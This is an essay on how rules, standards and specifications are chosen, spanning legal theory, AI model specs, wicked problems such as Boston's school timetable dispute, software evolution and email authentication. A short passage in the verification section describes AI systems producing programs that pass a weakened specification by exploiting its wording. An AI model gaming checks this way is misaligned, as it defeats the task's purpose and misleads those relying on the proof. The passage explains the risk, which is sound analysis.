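A lawmaker who cannot foresee every case can still choose how much to settle in advance. A traffic law may set a limit of 55 miles per hour, or it may require a reasonable speed and leave a court to decide later what was reasonable. Lawyers usually call the first a rule and the second a standard, but definitions vary. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them only by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, and courts decide the content of a standard afterwards.

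His model has three stages. At promulgation, the government drafts and issues the law. People then decide what to do, perhaps after paying for legal advice. At adjudication, a court or other official applies the law to what they did. Whether the law is a rule or a standard, somebody has to find out which conduct is harmful. The choice affects who does that work and how many times.

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, uses chemical waste as an example. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids releasing "hazardous" substances and leaves the courts to decide which substances qualify. The government needs studies and safety thresholds before it can write the list, but then a business only has to read it. Under the standard, each business has to investigate its own waste and predict how a court would classify it, and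 the court may have to investigate again.

Kaplow recommends a rule for the fluids that dry cleaners and garages dispose of, because these businesses all dispose of the same few fluids and most are too small to work out the effects for themselves. A standard is better for a rare chemical, because it may never be released, and a study of how to dispose of it would then be wasted. Kaplow acknowledges that Ehrlich and Posner had already made a number of these points about costs and behaviour in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974).

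Rules also tend to produce better behaviour, because people can find out what the law requires before they act. Fewer people give up a harmless activity out of caution, and fewer cause harm because they wrongly believe that no court will object. Montana once replaced a numerical speed limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. According to Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, this led to much litigation, and the state's supreme court struck the law down because it did not give drivers enough notice of their obligations.

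### When a rule is worth drafting

Ignoring the effects on behaviour, a rule is cheaper than a standard when

number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of drafting the rule

The saving per case is the cost of applying the standard once minus the cost of applying the rule once. These costs include what people spend working out their obligations as well as what courts spend.

In an invented example, a rule costs 100,000 to draft and 50 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 10,000 to draft and 500 to apply. The rule costs 90,000 more to draft but saves 450 per case, so it becomes cheaper after 200 cases. Over 1,000 cases, the rule costs 150,000 in total and the standard 510,000, but over 20 cases, the rule costs 101,000 and the standard 20,000.

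The number of court judgments is a poor guide to how often a law applies. Kaplow points out that a clear rule may lead many people to comply without dispute. Conversely, courts hear many negligence claims, but some types arise from situations so unusual that nobody would have written a rule for them.

Now suppose the requirement changes after every 150 cases, and the government has to draft a new rule each time at full cost. The wording of the standard can stay the same, because courts can change what they count as reasonable.

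| Cases so far | Rule that never changes | Rule redrafted every 150 cases | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 107,500 | 107,500 | 85,000 |
| 300 | 115,000 | 215,000 | 160,000 |
| 600 | 130,000 | 430,000 | 310,000 |
| 1,500 | 175,000 | 1,075,000 | 760,000 |

The redrafted rule never becomes the cheaper option, however many cases there are, because no version lasts for the 200 cases needed to recover its cost.

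This result depends on how much each revision costs. If the government could amend the old rule for 40,000 instead of starting again, the rule would cost 155,000 after 300 cases, slightly less than the standard. Kaplow observes that governments often revise their tax codes and environmental regulations, and that people still benefit from the guidance between revisions. Change also makes a standard more expensive to apply, because people find it harder to predict what a court will decide. A changing requirement is therefore a reason to avoid a rule, but not a decisive one.

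Real legislatures do not have figures like these. Eric Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, lists some of what they would need to know, including the cost of enforcement, the price of legal advice, and how likely accidents are when people do and do not know the law. A legislature that held hearings thorough enough to learn all this would also learn what the rule should say, and might as well issue it. If it first considered whether the hearings were worth their cost, it would need information to decide that too, and so on without end. Posner does not think this is a decisive objection to economic analysis, but he notes that legislatures and courts mostly imitate earlier law instead of calculating.

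He also doubts that a legislature would know enough to choose between a rule and a standard but too little to write the rule. For chemicals, at least, a legislature could quite possibly be in that position. An official can know that every town has a dry cleaner without knowing which cleaning fluids are poisonous. Knowing roughly how common a case will be is often enough to tell which form is better.

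### Timing and detail

Critics often complain that rules are both overinclusive, forbidding some harmless acts, and underinclusive, permitting some harmful ones. The law against sleeping in railway stations had both faults, because it punished the tired passenger and spared the man with the blanket. Standards are supposed to avoid these mistakes by letting a court consider everything relevant.

Kaplow argues that this confuses the choice of when to settle a law's content with the choice of how many distinctions the law should make. The table shows the four combinations for a law about speed.

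| | Few distinctions | Many distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Settled in advance | One limit for every road | A limit for each combination of road, vehicle and weather |
| Settled afterwards | A court asks only whether the driver was much faster than the other traffic | A court considers the road, the vehicle, the weather and the reason for the journey |

People who complain about rules usually compare a simple rule with a detailed standard. A detailed rule would lead to fewer mistakes than a simple standard, so the problem is the lack of detail rather than deciding in advance.

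Courts applying standards also consider less than people usually assume when they compare standards with rules. Kaplow points out that nobody commissions numerous expert studies for an ordinary negligence dispute over a modest sum. Tax codes and many safety regulations make far more distinctions than a jury would if it were simply asked, for example, what tax a person should pay. Even when a court makes fine distinctions, they influence behaviour only if people can predict them.

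The separation is convincing for cases that somebody has thought of, but open texture means that some cases will surprise the drafters, however much detail they include. A city could have written a hundred pages about vehicles in 1958 without mentioning electric scooters. A court deciding after scooters arrive has information that the drafters lacked, so in such cases deciding later has an advantage of its own.

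### Precedent

A standard can become more like a rule without any change in its wording. If everyone knows that the courts will rely on a recent government study of dangerous chemicals, businesses can consult the study much as they would a list. Precedent has a similar effect. When a court holds that a chemical is hazardous and later courts will follow its decision, the next business to use that chemical no longer has to guess whether it counts as hazardous. Kaplow calls this the partial conversion of a standard into a rule.

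Precedent seems to let courts write a specification gradually, with each decision adding a condition. But Kaplow asks why the authorities should wait for a case, since they have to formulate the rule eventually and nobody has its guidance until they do. Waiting makes sense if useful information will arrive in the meantime, but courts set many precedents knowing little more than they did at the start. A study commissioned at the start might provide many more data points than the single one a lawsuit provides.

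This is a good argument against delay when people already know what the open question is, as they do with a familiar chemical. It is weaker for electric scooters, because nobody could have commissioned a study of them before they were imagined.

Higher courts do not always want lower courts to turn standards into rules. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) describes several cases in which the US Supreme Court set a standard and forbade lower courts to develop subsidiary rules for applying it, so they had to apply the standard itself every time.

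### What a regulator learns when banks act first

Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider a different reason to wait. In Kaplow's analysis, anyone willing to pay for the relevant information can obtain it. But a bank regulator may not know how much it would cost each bank to hold more capital to protect against losses, and the banks, which do know, may not want to tell the regulator.

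Suppose, again with invented figures, that extra capital in one bank is worth 10 to everyone else. It costs some banks 6 and others 18, and the regulator has to set the same requirement for all of them. Requiring extra capital gains a net 4 for each low-cost bank and loses a net 8 for each high-cost bank, so it is worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of the banks have low costs. A regulator that issues a rule has to estimate that share beforehand.

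Under a standard, the regulator announces only that banks must take due care. The banks choose how much capital to hold, knowing that a requirement will follow. The regulator infers their likely costs from these choices, then sets the requirement. A bank that guessed too high has wasted money, while one that guessed too low must raise more capital later, at greater expense than if it had raised it at the start.

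A single large bank can influence the requirement in its own favour by deliberately holding little capital. If a later increase would be very expensive, the regulator will no longer consider it worthwhile. In that case, the regulator would do better to issue a rule first. When there are many small banks, none has enough influence to make this tactic worth trying. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that a standard is more attractive when the regulator is very uncertain about the banks' costs and when late adjustments are cheap.

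Their result comes from a theoretical model, without data from real banks, but it shows how an authority can learn from people's conduct something they have a reason to keep secret. Such secrecy was the first of the four obstacles to elicitation that Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh listed.

### Automated directives

*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) forecasts that choosing between rules and standards would become unnecessary. Lawmakers would enact a goal, and machines would translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios", which Casey and Niblett call micro-directives. For example, a driver's dashboard might show a speed limit adjusted for the road, the weather and the driver's own record. Such a law would be as detailed as the most careful standard, and people would know what it required before they acted.

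Law & Liberty predicts that the same technology will favour standards instead. An app could estimate what speed a court would consider reasonable at a given time and place, giving drivers the notice that Montana's law failed to provide.

A machine that issues directives needs a precise goal. If lawmakers told it only to minimise accidents, it could set every speed limit to zero. They would have to specify how much extra travel time is worth accepting to prevent an injury, and how much weight to give to fuel and pollution. Legislators who set a limit of 55 can avoid these questions, because they can vote for the same number for different reasons. Micro-directives would remove the need to write individual commands, but somebody would still have to specify what the commands are for.

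Lawmakers could avoid stating a goal by training a machine to predict how judges would decide. The machine would reproduce any bias the judges shared, and it would have little training data in areas where few people sue. If its predictions replaced trials, judges would no longer issue new judgments showing how the law should treat new situations.

The choice of model would matter too. *Unstable Personalized Law* (2024) points out that predictions about the same person can change from one version of a model to the next. A driver's limit might therefore fall after a software update, even though neither the driver nor the road had changed. Different models also disagree, as He and colleagues found when they had five interpret the same written principles.

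In *The Death of Law?*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) object to replacing general rules with personalised directives, even if the predictions behind the directives are accurate and stable. They accept that general rules are somewhat arbitrary, because the line could always have been drawn elsewhere. But they argue that general rules let people take responsibility for their own lives, and that officials who apply them can give the rule as their reason. If a directive comes from a pattern in data, citizens cannot understand it as a reasoned decision by the state. Endicott and Yeung would allow personalised directives only in areas that do not need general rules or human decisions, and they describe wholesale use of them as the death of law rather than a new form of it.

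Their objection is about legitimate government, so it would not apply to a company that wanted individual settings for its own machines. But everyone, including such a company, needs a goal. Prediction has become much easier since 2017, which makes both detailed rules and standards easier to use. The choice between them remains, and prediction cannot determine how lawmakers should weigh travelling time against injuries.

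### Written guidance for AI models

AI developers face a similar choice when they write down how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a "formal framework for model behavior". The Model Spec is written in English, so a verifier could not use it as a formal specification.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version that mixed rules and standards. That version gave default guidance on formatting and delivery, covering bullet points, code snippets and spoken conversations, and OpenAI intended it to include every reason a model should refuse a request. It also asked for a "warm, empathetic, and helpful" style, which left the model to judge what that meant in each conversation. As models become more capable, a developer might replace more of the detailed guidance with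 broad principles like this one.

A popular chatbot answers an enormous number of requests, but Kaplow's argument about frequency counts against such a change only if a rule saves something on each one. The chatbot applies the guidance itself, and a rule helps it less as its judgment improves. If applying the standard cost 60 instead of 500 in the invented example, the rule would save only 10 per case and would need 9,000 cases to recover its extra cost. Conversations also vary so much that a narrow rule about style may rarely apply. The disadvantage of the change is that people outside the company could predict less from the text. A business that builds a product on the model might have to test how the model formats an answer instead of looking up the guidance.

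*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how such documents influence a model. During training, people and other AI systems evaluate the model's outputs against the written principles, and developers use the results to adjust the model. As in a court, the judgment comes after the act and affects later conduct. However, the effect of these judgments is held in the model's numerical parameters rather than in a text that anyone can read and challenge, as a court's precedent is.

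Kolt and colleagues propose three ways for developers to make more use of law. AI systems could comply with the content of laws; for example, a system marketing a product would not make fraudulent statements. They could use methods of legal interpretation when their instructions do not settle a case. Developers could also use legal concepts to structure how they deal with reliability, trust and cooperation.

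The first proposal would give developers content from public institutions instead of a company, but that content would not always be rules. One example is a medical system that has to meet the legal standard of care, which depends on what a court later considers adequate. Kolt and colleagues list formal guarantees and probabilistic specifications as possible levels of assurance that a system complies with the law. A formal guarantee would first require somebody to express the standard of care as exact conditions.

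The second proposal includes something like precedent. Developers would collect past decisions, and a system facing a new case would reason by analogy with them. It could also follow established principles for reading legal texts or consider a law's purpose. The tests by He and colleagues suggest that prescribing a method will not reliably produce agreement. Kolt and colleagues themselves present legal alignment as a lower bound on acceptable behaviour, to be used with other approaches.

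### A proof made before use

A court can decide what "reasonable speed" means after a journey, but a verifier has to approve a car's software beforehand. Somebody must therefore replace "reasonable" with a condition such as a maximum speed for each type of road and weather, which turns the standard into a rule. The verifier can then prove that the software obeys the rule, but not that a court will consider the resulting speed reasonable.

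Standards influence people partly because people anticipate how a court will decide. A driver who sees ice on the road may slow down for fear of being held liable. Finished software in a self-driving car will slow down only if its developers have provided for ice. If the car injures someone, a court can award damages and explain what the car should have done, but only after the injury has happened.

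Some legal decisions are closer to verification. When an authority grants a licence or issues an injunction, it rules on conduct that has not yet happened. Kaplow notes that the difference between settling content early and late may then disappear, because the decision comes before its effects in either case. Similarly, an engineer could examine tomorrow's schedule for an electrical grid and judge whether it was reasonable without having written a rule. This works for a single plan whose consequences the engineer can examine, but a program that controls the grid for ten years will encounter situations the engineer never considered. Either a person must judge each of them, as when the park gate calls an attendant, or somebody must supply the criterion in advance.

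More specific rules can also be easier to evade. Kaplow observes this about tax laws, so some uncertainty about the law may be desirable. An AI system searching for any program that passes a check can exploit the wording in the same way, even without intending to evade anything. In Agrawal's experiment, many programs that passed a weakened specification failed the full one. A court applying a standard could reject a program for defeating the purpose of the task, but a verifier has to accept any program that meets the specification. The people who write the specification therefore need to find any gaps before they rely on the proof.

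## Problems whose formulation is itself in dispute

On many public questions, people disagree about what the problem is, whereas legislators choosing between a speed limit and a "reasonable speed" agree that the law is about driving too fast. Horst Rittel, a professor of design, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, called problems of the disputed kind "wicked problems" in their 1973 paper "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning", meaning tricky rather than immoral. They contrasted them with "tame" problems, such as a chess problem, where the rules are fixed and anyone can tell whether a solution works.

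Rittel and Webber gave wicked problems ten properties. The table groups them by what they deny to someone writing a specification.

| What the writer lacks | Properties of a wicked problem |
|---|---|
| A definitive formulation | It has no definitive formulation. It may be a symptom of another problem. People can explain it in several ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy. |
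| A stopping rule | Nothing in the problem tells planners when they have finished. There is no complete list of possible solutions. |
| A true-or-false verdict | Solutions are good or bad, not true or false. |
| A final test | No test, immediate or ultimate, settles whether a solution worked. |
| A free second attempt | Every attempt has lasting effects. Every problem is essentially unique. The planner has no right to be wrong. |

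If a city has traffic jams because it has too few roads, planners should specify new roads, but if the cause is that people live too far from their jobs, planners should specify housing. Traffic could always flow a little better, so planners usually stop when the money runs out. A new road helps some residents and harms others, and its effects keep appearing for decades as people move house. The city cannot cheaply remove the road and try something else.

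### Boston's school start times

In 2016 Boston's public school district spent $120 million on busing nearly 30,000 students. It staggered school start times so that each bus could make several trips. Many high schools started before 8 a.m., which is bad for teenagers' health, and wealthier and whiter schools tended to have better times. The law professor Ellen Goodman describes the district's attempt to change these start times in a two-part essay that concludes with *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019).

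After consulting the public, officials chose two main goals: efficient bus routes, and start times that balanced fairness and cost. They also wanted more high school students to start after 8 a.m. and fewer elementary school children to finish after 4 p.m. According to Goodman, they chose these goals over "minimizing overall change in the system". In 2017 the district held a contest for algorithms to meet its goals. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won both the bus-route and start-time parts.

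By the district's own measures, their timetable was a great improvement. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the share of students in grades 7 to 12 who started at 8 a.m. or later would rise from 27% to over 94%. White students were the most likely of the large racial or ethnic groups to have the popular start times between 8 and 9 a.m., but only 39% of them did. Under the plan, about 54% of each group would. Anyone with the timetable and the enrolment figures could check these results.

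The School Committee approved the policy on 6 December 2017, according to the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). The timetable changed the start time of 84% of schools. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that one three-year-old's school would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Some elementary schools would move from 9:30 to 7:15. Parents objected that children would lose sleep and families would have to pay for more after-school care. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms".

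On 22 December the district withdrew the new start times. In a letter quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017), the superintendent, Tommy Chang, acknowledged that the new times had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

### What the families rejected

The protesters did not accuse the program of failing to meet its goals. In 2017, the parents' group Quest Parents shared the Boston Globe article *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* and asked why people had blamed algorithms for political decisions.

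A simplified version of the problem shows where such decisions enter the mathematics. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, consider ten schools in San Francisco, each of which must start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible timetables. In one of their examples, a school principal wants to avoid having too many students start at once, because this makes busing expensive, and also wants to keep changes small. The principal gives the first aim twice the weight of the second. With both quantities on a common scale, the program looks for the timetable with the lowest value of

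2 × (largest number of students starting at once) + 1 × (average change in start time)

A computer can calculate this value for any timetable, but it cannot derive the weights 2 and 1 from facts about buses. Somebody has to decide how much disruption a cheaper bus service is worth. Boston officials had left disruption out of their goals.

They also had to decide what fairness meant. Goodman lists three possibilities: sharing the unpopular start times equally between groups, sharing the disruption equally, or giving each family what it needs. These can conflict. If one group has better start times today, the other groups' times must improve more to become equal, which disrupts their routines more. The plan gave minority students better start times on average, but the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed it because poorer households would find it harder to adjust.

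The researchers later put more emphasis on how the district had made the decision. Delarue and Martin worked with Zhen Lian on new start times for San Francisco, and their paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, attributes earlier failures to policy issues rather than poor optimisation. An earlier abstract by Lian, in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, describes a "chicken-and-egg dilemma" in which policymakers know the aims but cannot solve the optimisation problem, while researchers can solve it but do not know enough about the aims. Drossman and colleagues say more directly that the Boston attempt failed because stakeholders felt excluded.

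For San Francisco, the researchers built a fast algorithm and interactive tools that let policymakers explore many timetables. The district changed the hours of all 133 of its schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year on transport. This suggests that involving people helps, but it does not show that the same tools would have rescued Boston's plan, since both the city and the plan were different.

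Boston had held 17 community meetings, and its consultation had reached about 10,000 people, but they discussed what they wanted in general and had no chance to try out the model. Some parents who might have accepted earlier starts in principle objected when they saw the actual times. Goodman thinks better explanations and tools might have helped, but also that too many families might have found the change unacceptable however the district explained it. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) noted that the district's survey had already found parents with opposing preferences within every school.

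### Ignorance and disagreement

People may be unable to write a specification because they do not understand the problem, or because they understand it but want different things. The term "wicked problem" covers both. In *The politicality of problem structuring*, Hoppe and Turnbull distinguish the two cases by how certain the relevant knowledge is and how far people agree on values and interests. This gives four types of problem, shown below with examples from school transport.

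| | People agree on what they want | People disagree on what they want |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge is fairly certain** | Structured: find cheaper routes for a fixed timetable | Moderately structured: decide whose children get the 7:15 start |
| **Knowledge is uncertain** | Moderately structured: find out which changes would help teenagers sleep more | Unstructured: make the school system fair |

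Research or a pilot scheme may supply what a specification needs when the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, but may not help when people disagree. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) examines climate change, genetically modified food and hydraulic fracturing, and concludes that more information alone is unlikely to resolve such disputes.

An experiment by Drossman and colleagues illustrates how better communication can help an AI agent find the timetable a stakeholder wants. Language models played parents, principals and other stakeholders, each with a hidden formula for scoring timetables, and the agent proposed timetables to them. It found the stakeholder's best timetable in 65% of conversations, compared with 17% when it had only a single exchange. So even a stakeholder who tried to explain everything at the start usually left the agent without enough information. But these were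 simulated people, and each conversation served only one of them. A principal and a transport coordinator could each get their preferred timetable, and the district would still have to choose between them.

### Three plans with no majority ranking

Majority voting may not produce a ranking. Suppose a school district has three plans. "Swap" starts high schools later and elementary schools earlier, which saves money. "Stay" keeps today's timetable. "Spend" starts only the high schools later and pays for extra buses by cutting something else. Three stakeholders rank the plans as follows.

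| Stakeholder | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget officer | Swap | Stay | Spend |
| Parent of a young child | Stay | Spend | Swap |
| Parent of a teenager | Spend | Swap | Stay |

Each ranking makes sense. The officer wants to save money. The young child's parent would rather have the cuts than an early start. The teenager's parent wants high school to start later but would prefer not to impose an early start on younger children.

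Now compare the plans two at a time. The officer and the teenager's parent prefer Swap to Stay. The officer and the young child's parent prefer Stay to Spend. The two parents prefer Spend to Swap. Each comparison has a 2–1 majority, and together they form a circle:

Swap beats Stay, Stay beats Spend, Spend beats Swap

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. Suppose that someone writes the requirement as a formal specification:

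Best(x) ↔ for every other plan y: a majority prefers x to y

The formula is precise, but no plan satisfies it. Asking the stakeholders more questions will not help if they have thought the matter through, because the specification fails even though their preferences are clear.

The district could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining plan. If it starts with Swap against Stay, Swap wins and then loses to Spend. If it starts with Stay against Spend, Swap wins in the end, and if it starts with Spend against Swap, Stay wins. Whoever sets the order of voting therefore chooses the plan. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't settle the matter either, because every plan ties at three points.

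Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No method can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, always respect unanimous preferences, and compare two options using only people's rankings of those two, unless it lets one person's preferences decide everything. A district can escape this result by measuring how strongly people feel and adding up the scores, but it then has to decide how to compare one parent's lost sleep with another's childcare bill, which means choosing weights again.

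Disagreement does not always produce a cycle. If an odd number of parents were choosing a single start time, and each liked a time less the further it was from their favourite, the middle favourite would beat any other time in a majority vote. Nobody has shown that preferences in Boston formed a cycle. The example shows only that people writing a specification cannot assume a majority ranking exists.

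### Critics of the category

Hoppe and Turnbull accept that some disputes are very hard to resolve but deny that wicked problems are a distinct class. In their view, a problem is a judgement people make about a situation, which may seem unstructured now and structured later. Their earlier paper, *Problematizing ‘wickedness’* (2018), attributes the difficulty mainly to the political distance between the people involved. Those people can make progress by settling smaller questions and negotiating partial answers.

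Herbert Simon argued in 1973 that most well-structured problems were once ill-structured, until professionals gradually broke them down. Compilers fit this account, but it is less reassuring about school timetables, because decades of research would not bring families who want different start times into agreement.

Other critics keep the term but make it a matter of degree. In a 2017 paper, summarised in ANZSOG's *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021), John Alford and Brian Head complain that people treat all wicked problems alike and expect either a complete transformation or defeat. They sort problems into nine combinations, from tame to very wicked, by whether decision-makers know the problem and its solution and whether knowledge and interests are divided among stakeholders. *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* reports a survey of policy experts that also counts against simply dividing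 problems into wicked and tame. The experts saw few, if any, policy problems as having all the attributes of wickedness, although single attributes could still help describe a problem.

The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos are harsher in the Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems*, where they call the ten properties a "hodgepodge" that can make either every social problem wicked or almost none. They also argue that Rittel and Webber compared planning with a caricature of science, and that social scientists now test policies in field experiments. Such experiments are a strong objection to the claim that nobody can test a social policy. They do less to resolve conflicts of interest, because an experiment can measure how much longer teenagers sleep but not how much inconvenience to other families the extra sleep justifies.

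*The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas* (Pesch and Vermaas, 2020) argues that readers have paid too much attention to the ten properties and too little to three dilemmas at the end of the 1973 paper. The most important dilemma for a specification is that no theory of the public good is acceptable to everyone. Pesch and Vermaas argue that better administrative methods cannot remove this difficulty, because government institutions assume a single public good. San Francisco did reach a decision, but a city can agree to a timetable without agreeing on a theory of the public good.

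### The properties that limit a specification

Several of the ten properties do not prevent anyone from writing a specification. Nobody can list every proof of a conjecture, but a computer can check a proof it is given, so a complete list of solutions is unnecessary. Every problem is unique in some way, yet the San Francisco team could learn from Boston. The planner's responsibility for mistakes is a moral matter. A district can also create a stopping rule, such as accepting any timetable that lets 90% of teenagers start after 8 a.m.

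Some projects are easier to retry than others. Boston withdrew its school timetable before any child had followed it. The district gave up as much as $15 million a year in savings, but this was still much easier than removing a motorway. When a plan cannot be reversed, planners have to get the specification right before they learn what it left out.

The claim that these problems have no final test holds in a weaker form. Researchers can measure many effects of a policy once it is in place, but a verifier has to approve the plan beforehand, so it must rely on domain assumptions about how people will respond.

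The strongest limits are that these problems have no true-or-false verdict and no definitive formulation. The claim that 94% of older students start at 8 a.m. or later is either true or false, but whether that justifies a 7:15 start for small children depends on whose interests count and by how much. An elected body can settle the question by vote, and a verifier can then prove that a timetable follows the decision. That proof gives the families who lost the vote no reason to accept the goal, and they may get it changed, as Boston's parents did within about two weeks.

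The protest was about start times, and the district kept the algorithm's new bus routing, which eliminated close to 50 unnecessary routes and saved an estimated $3–5 million a year.

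## How using a product changes what is required of it

Parents in Boston rejected a school timetable before any child had followed it, but other requirements appear only after people have used a product for some time, and a few exist only because people are using it. Meir Lehman, whose research on how programs change began with a confidential 1969 study at IBM, tried to distinguish programs whose requirements change with use from the rest.

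### Three classes of program

Lehman divided programs into three types in a 1980 paper, which *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020) summarises. An S-type program, such as one that sorts a list of numbers, has a specification that defines it completely. People accept the program if it satisfies the specification and reject it otherwise. Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, point out that any property the specification omits may be present or absent "at the programmer's whim".

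A P-type program deals with a problem that people can state but cannot solve exactly. The rules of chess are precise, for example, but no computer can examine every possible game, so the programmer must choose which moves to examine and how to judge a position. If the program plays badly, the programmer revises those choices, even though the rules of chess have not changed.

An E-type program, such as a payroll or booking system, carries out part of a human activity and becomes embedded in it. People judge it by its results. Lehman wrote that such a program may be "formally correct but useless", and that another may violate its specification and still satisfy its users.

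Lehman and Ramil later dropped the P-type, because they could classify such programs as S-type or E-type. They class most of the systems that organisations depend on as E-type. The boundary between S-type and E-type isn't sharp either. A compiler with a formal specification is S-type, but it has to change when the programming language does. In 1980 Lehman asserted that engineers can always divide a large program until every module is S-type. Each module could then be checked against its specification, but the specifications depend on what people want from the whole system, and Lehman and Ramil expect them to change as those wants change.

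### A clinic that takes bookings online

Suppose that a clinic takes bookings by telephone. Patients have to ring at eight in the morning and wait in a queue, so few of them book unless they mean to come. The clinic wants to see people as soon as possible. It commissions an online system, and the specification gives each person who asks the earliest free appointment. To get from this specification to the clinic's requirement, one needs a domain assumption:

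for every appointment a: Booked(a) → Attended(a)

The analysts for a clinic's booking system assumed that patients book only when they need an appointment, which was nearly true at the time. Once the system opens, booking takes twenty seconds, and some patients start to reserve an appointment in case they feel worse by Thursday, then forget to cancel it. Doctors sit idle while other patients wait longer than before. The software still gives everyone the earliest free appointment, but it has made the analysts' assumption false by making booking so quick.

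The clinic now needs to limit how many appointments a patient can hold, which would have been pointless when booking was a nuisance. If it sets the limit at two, some families may book under one another's names, and the clinic will need a way to detect that. Each version of the system changes how patients behave, which changes what the next version has to do.

Lehman, in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, attributes part of the need for change to this kind of feedback and part to other causes. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the system. Developers leave features out to meet a budget or a deadline, and users do that work by hand until they lose patience. Users also expect more as they become familiar with a system and as competing products appear.

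### Two laws and their tests

Lehman eventually formulated eight "laws of software evolution", two of which bear directly on requirements. According to the law of continuing change, an E-type program becomes less and less satisfactory unless people continually adapt it. According to the law of declining quality, users will perceive such a program as getting worse, even if its code has not deteriorated, unless its developers rigorously maintain it and adapt it to its changing surroundings.

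Lehman first based the laws on one IBM operating system, OS/360. He later drew on about five systems, with around twenty data points in the best case, and acknowledged that this was too little data for statistical proof.

Later researchers could study the histories of open-source programs. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) compares the main studies. All of them supported the law of continuing change and a related law that a program's functions must keep growing to keep users satisfied. Most rejected the law that a program becomes more complex as people change it.

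In *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (2011), Neamtiu, Xie and Chen tested all eight of Lehman's laws on nine open-source programs, covering 705 releases and a combined 108 years of development. Only the laws of continuing change and continuing growth held for every program. But they had selected programs with at least five years of releases, including several major releases in the last year studied, so the programs were almost certain to show continuing change.

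The same difficulty affects larger samples. One study used 8,621 projects from the hosting site SourceForge, many of them small or abandoned. Herraiz and colleagues argue that a project that has stopped changing does not count as E-type. If so, no idle project can be evidence against the law. Measuring the size of programs that did change also cannot test the law's "or else" clause, which concerns programs that are not adapted. A better test would compare users' satisfaction with similar programs, some that developers had adapted and some that they had left alone.

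Studies of Lehman's law of declining quality have produced conflicting results. One team found that the Linux kernel was improving, based on an index of how easy its code is to maintain. Another considered the law possibly confirmed, because the number of recorded defects in open-source projects tends to grow. Lehman held that quality must ultimately relate to user satisfaction, which neither measure captures, since code can become easier to maintain even as users become less happy with what it does.

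### Email and forged senders

*Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) specifies how one computer passes a message to another. The aim is to transfer mail "reliably and efficiently". The sending computer names the sender, then each recipient, and then transmits the text. In one example, Smith writes from a computer called Alpha to Jones, Green and Brown at another called Beta. Beta has no user called Green, so it rejects that recipient and accepts the message for the other two.

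Beta does not check that the message is from Smith. It needs a correct recipient to deliver the message, and it can use the sender's address to report errors. If somebody else had given Smith's address as the sender's, Beta could have delivered the message just as reliably and efficiently, and both computers would have followed the protocol.

Email worked well and spread to the general public, which made it worth abusing. Sending a message cost almost nothing, and most recipients knew nothing about the computer it came from. Advertisers sent unwanted messages in bulk, and swindlers forged addresses that people trusted.

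Authenticating the sender then became a requirement. DMARC, a current scheme, lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publish a preference for how others should handle mail that fails a check on the use of that domain. The latest version is *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, edited by Herr and Levine (2026). The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in May, moving the protocol onto its track for official standards (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026). A message that passes the check may still be unwanted, since a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it properly.

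The problem was foreseeable. Eight years before Postel's specification, Thomas (1974) asked in *On the problem of signature authentication for network mail* how a recipient could be "certain" who had sent a message. He proposed that each computer reserve a channel for its authorised mail program. The receiving computer would mark messages from that channel as authentic, and readers would decide how far to trust the sending computer. Thomas noted that security-conscious users of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, were already forming opinions about how secure its various computers were.

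He rejected passwords partly because truly secure mail would probably need one for each pair of computers, or N × N for a network of N (10,000 passwords for 100 computers). But his own proposal depended on readers knowing which computers were well run, which also becomes impossible on a large network. Linn (1987), in *Privacy Enhancement for Internet Electronic Mail*, later proposed procedures for encrypting and authenticating messages. So the question was on record before 1982, and mass use increased the number of people who needed an answer and changed which answers would work.

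### Specifications that change during construction

Some requirements change before anyone has used the product. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) opposed the advice to complete a specification before implementing it, arguing that engineers cannot separate the two activities.

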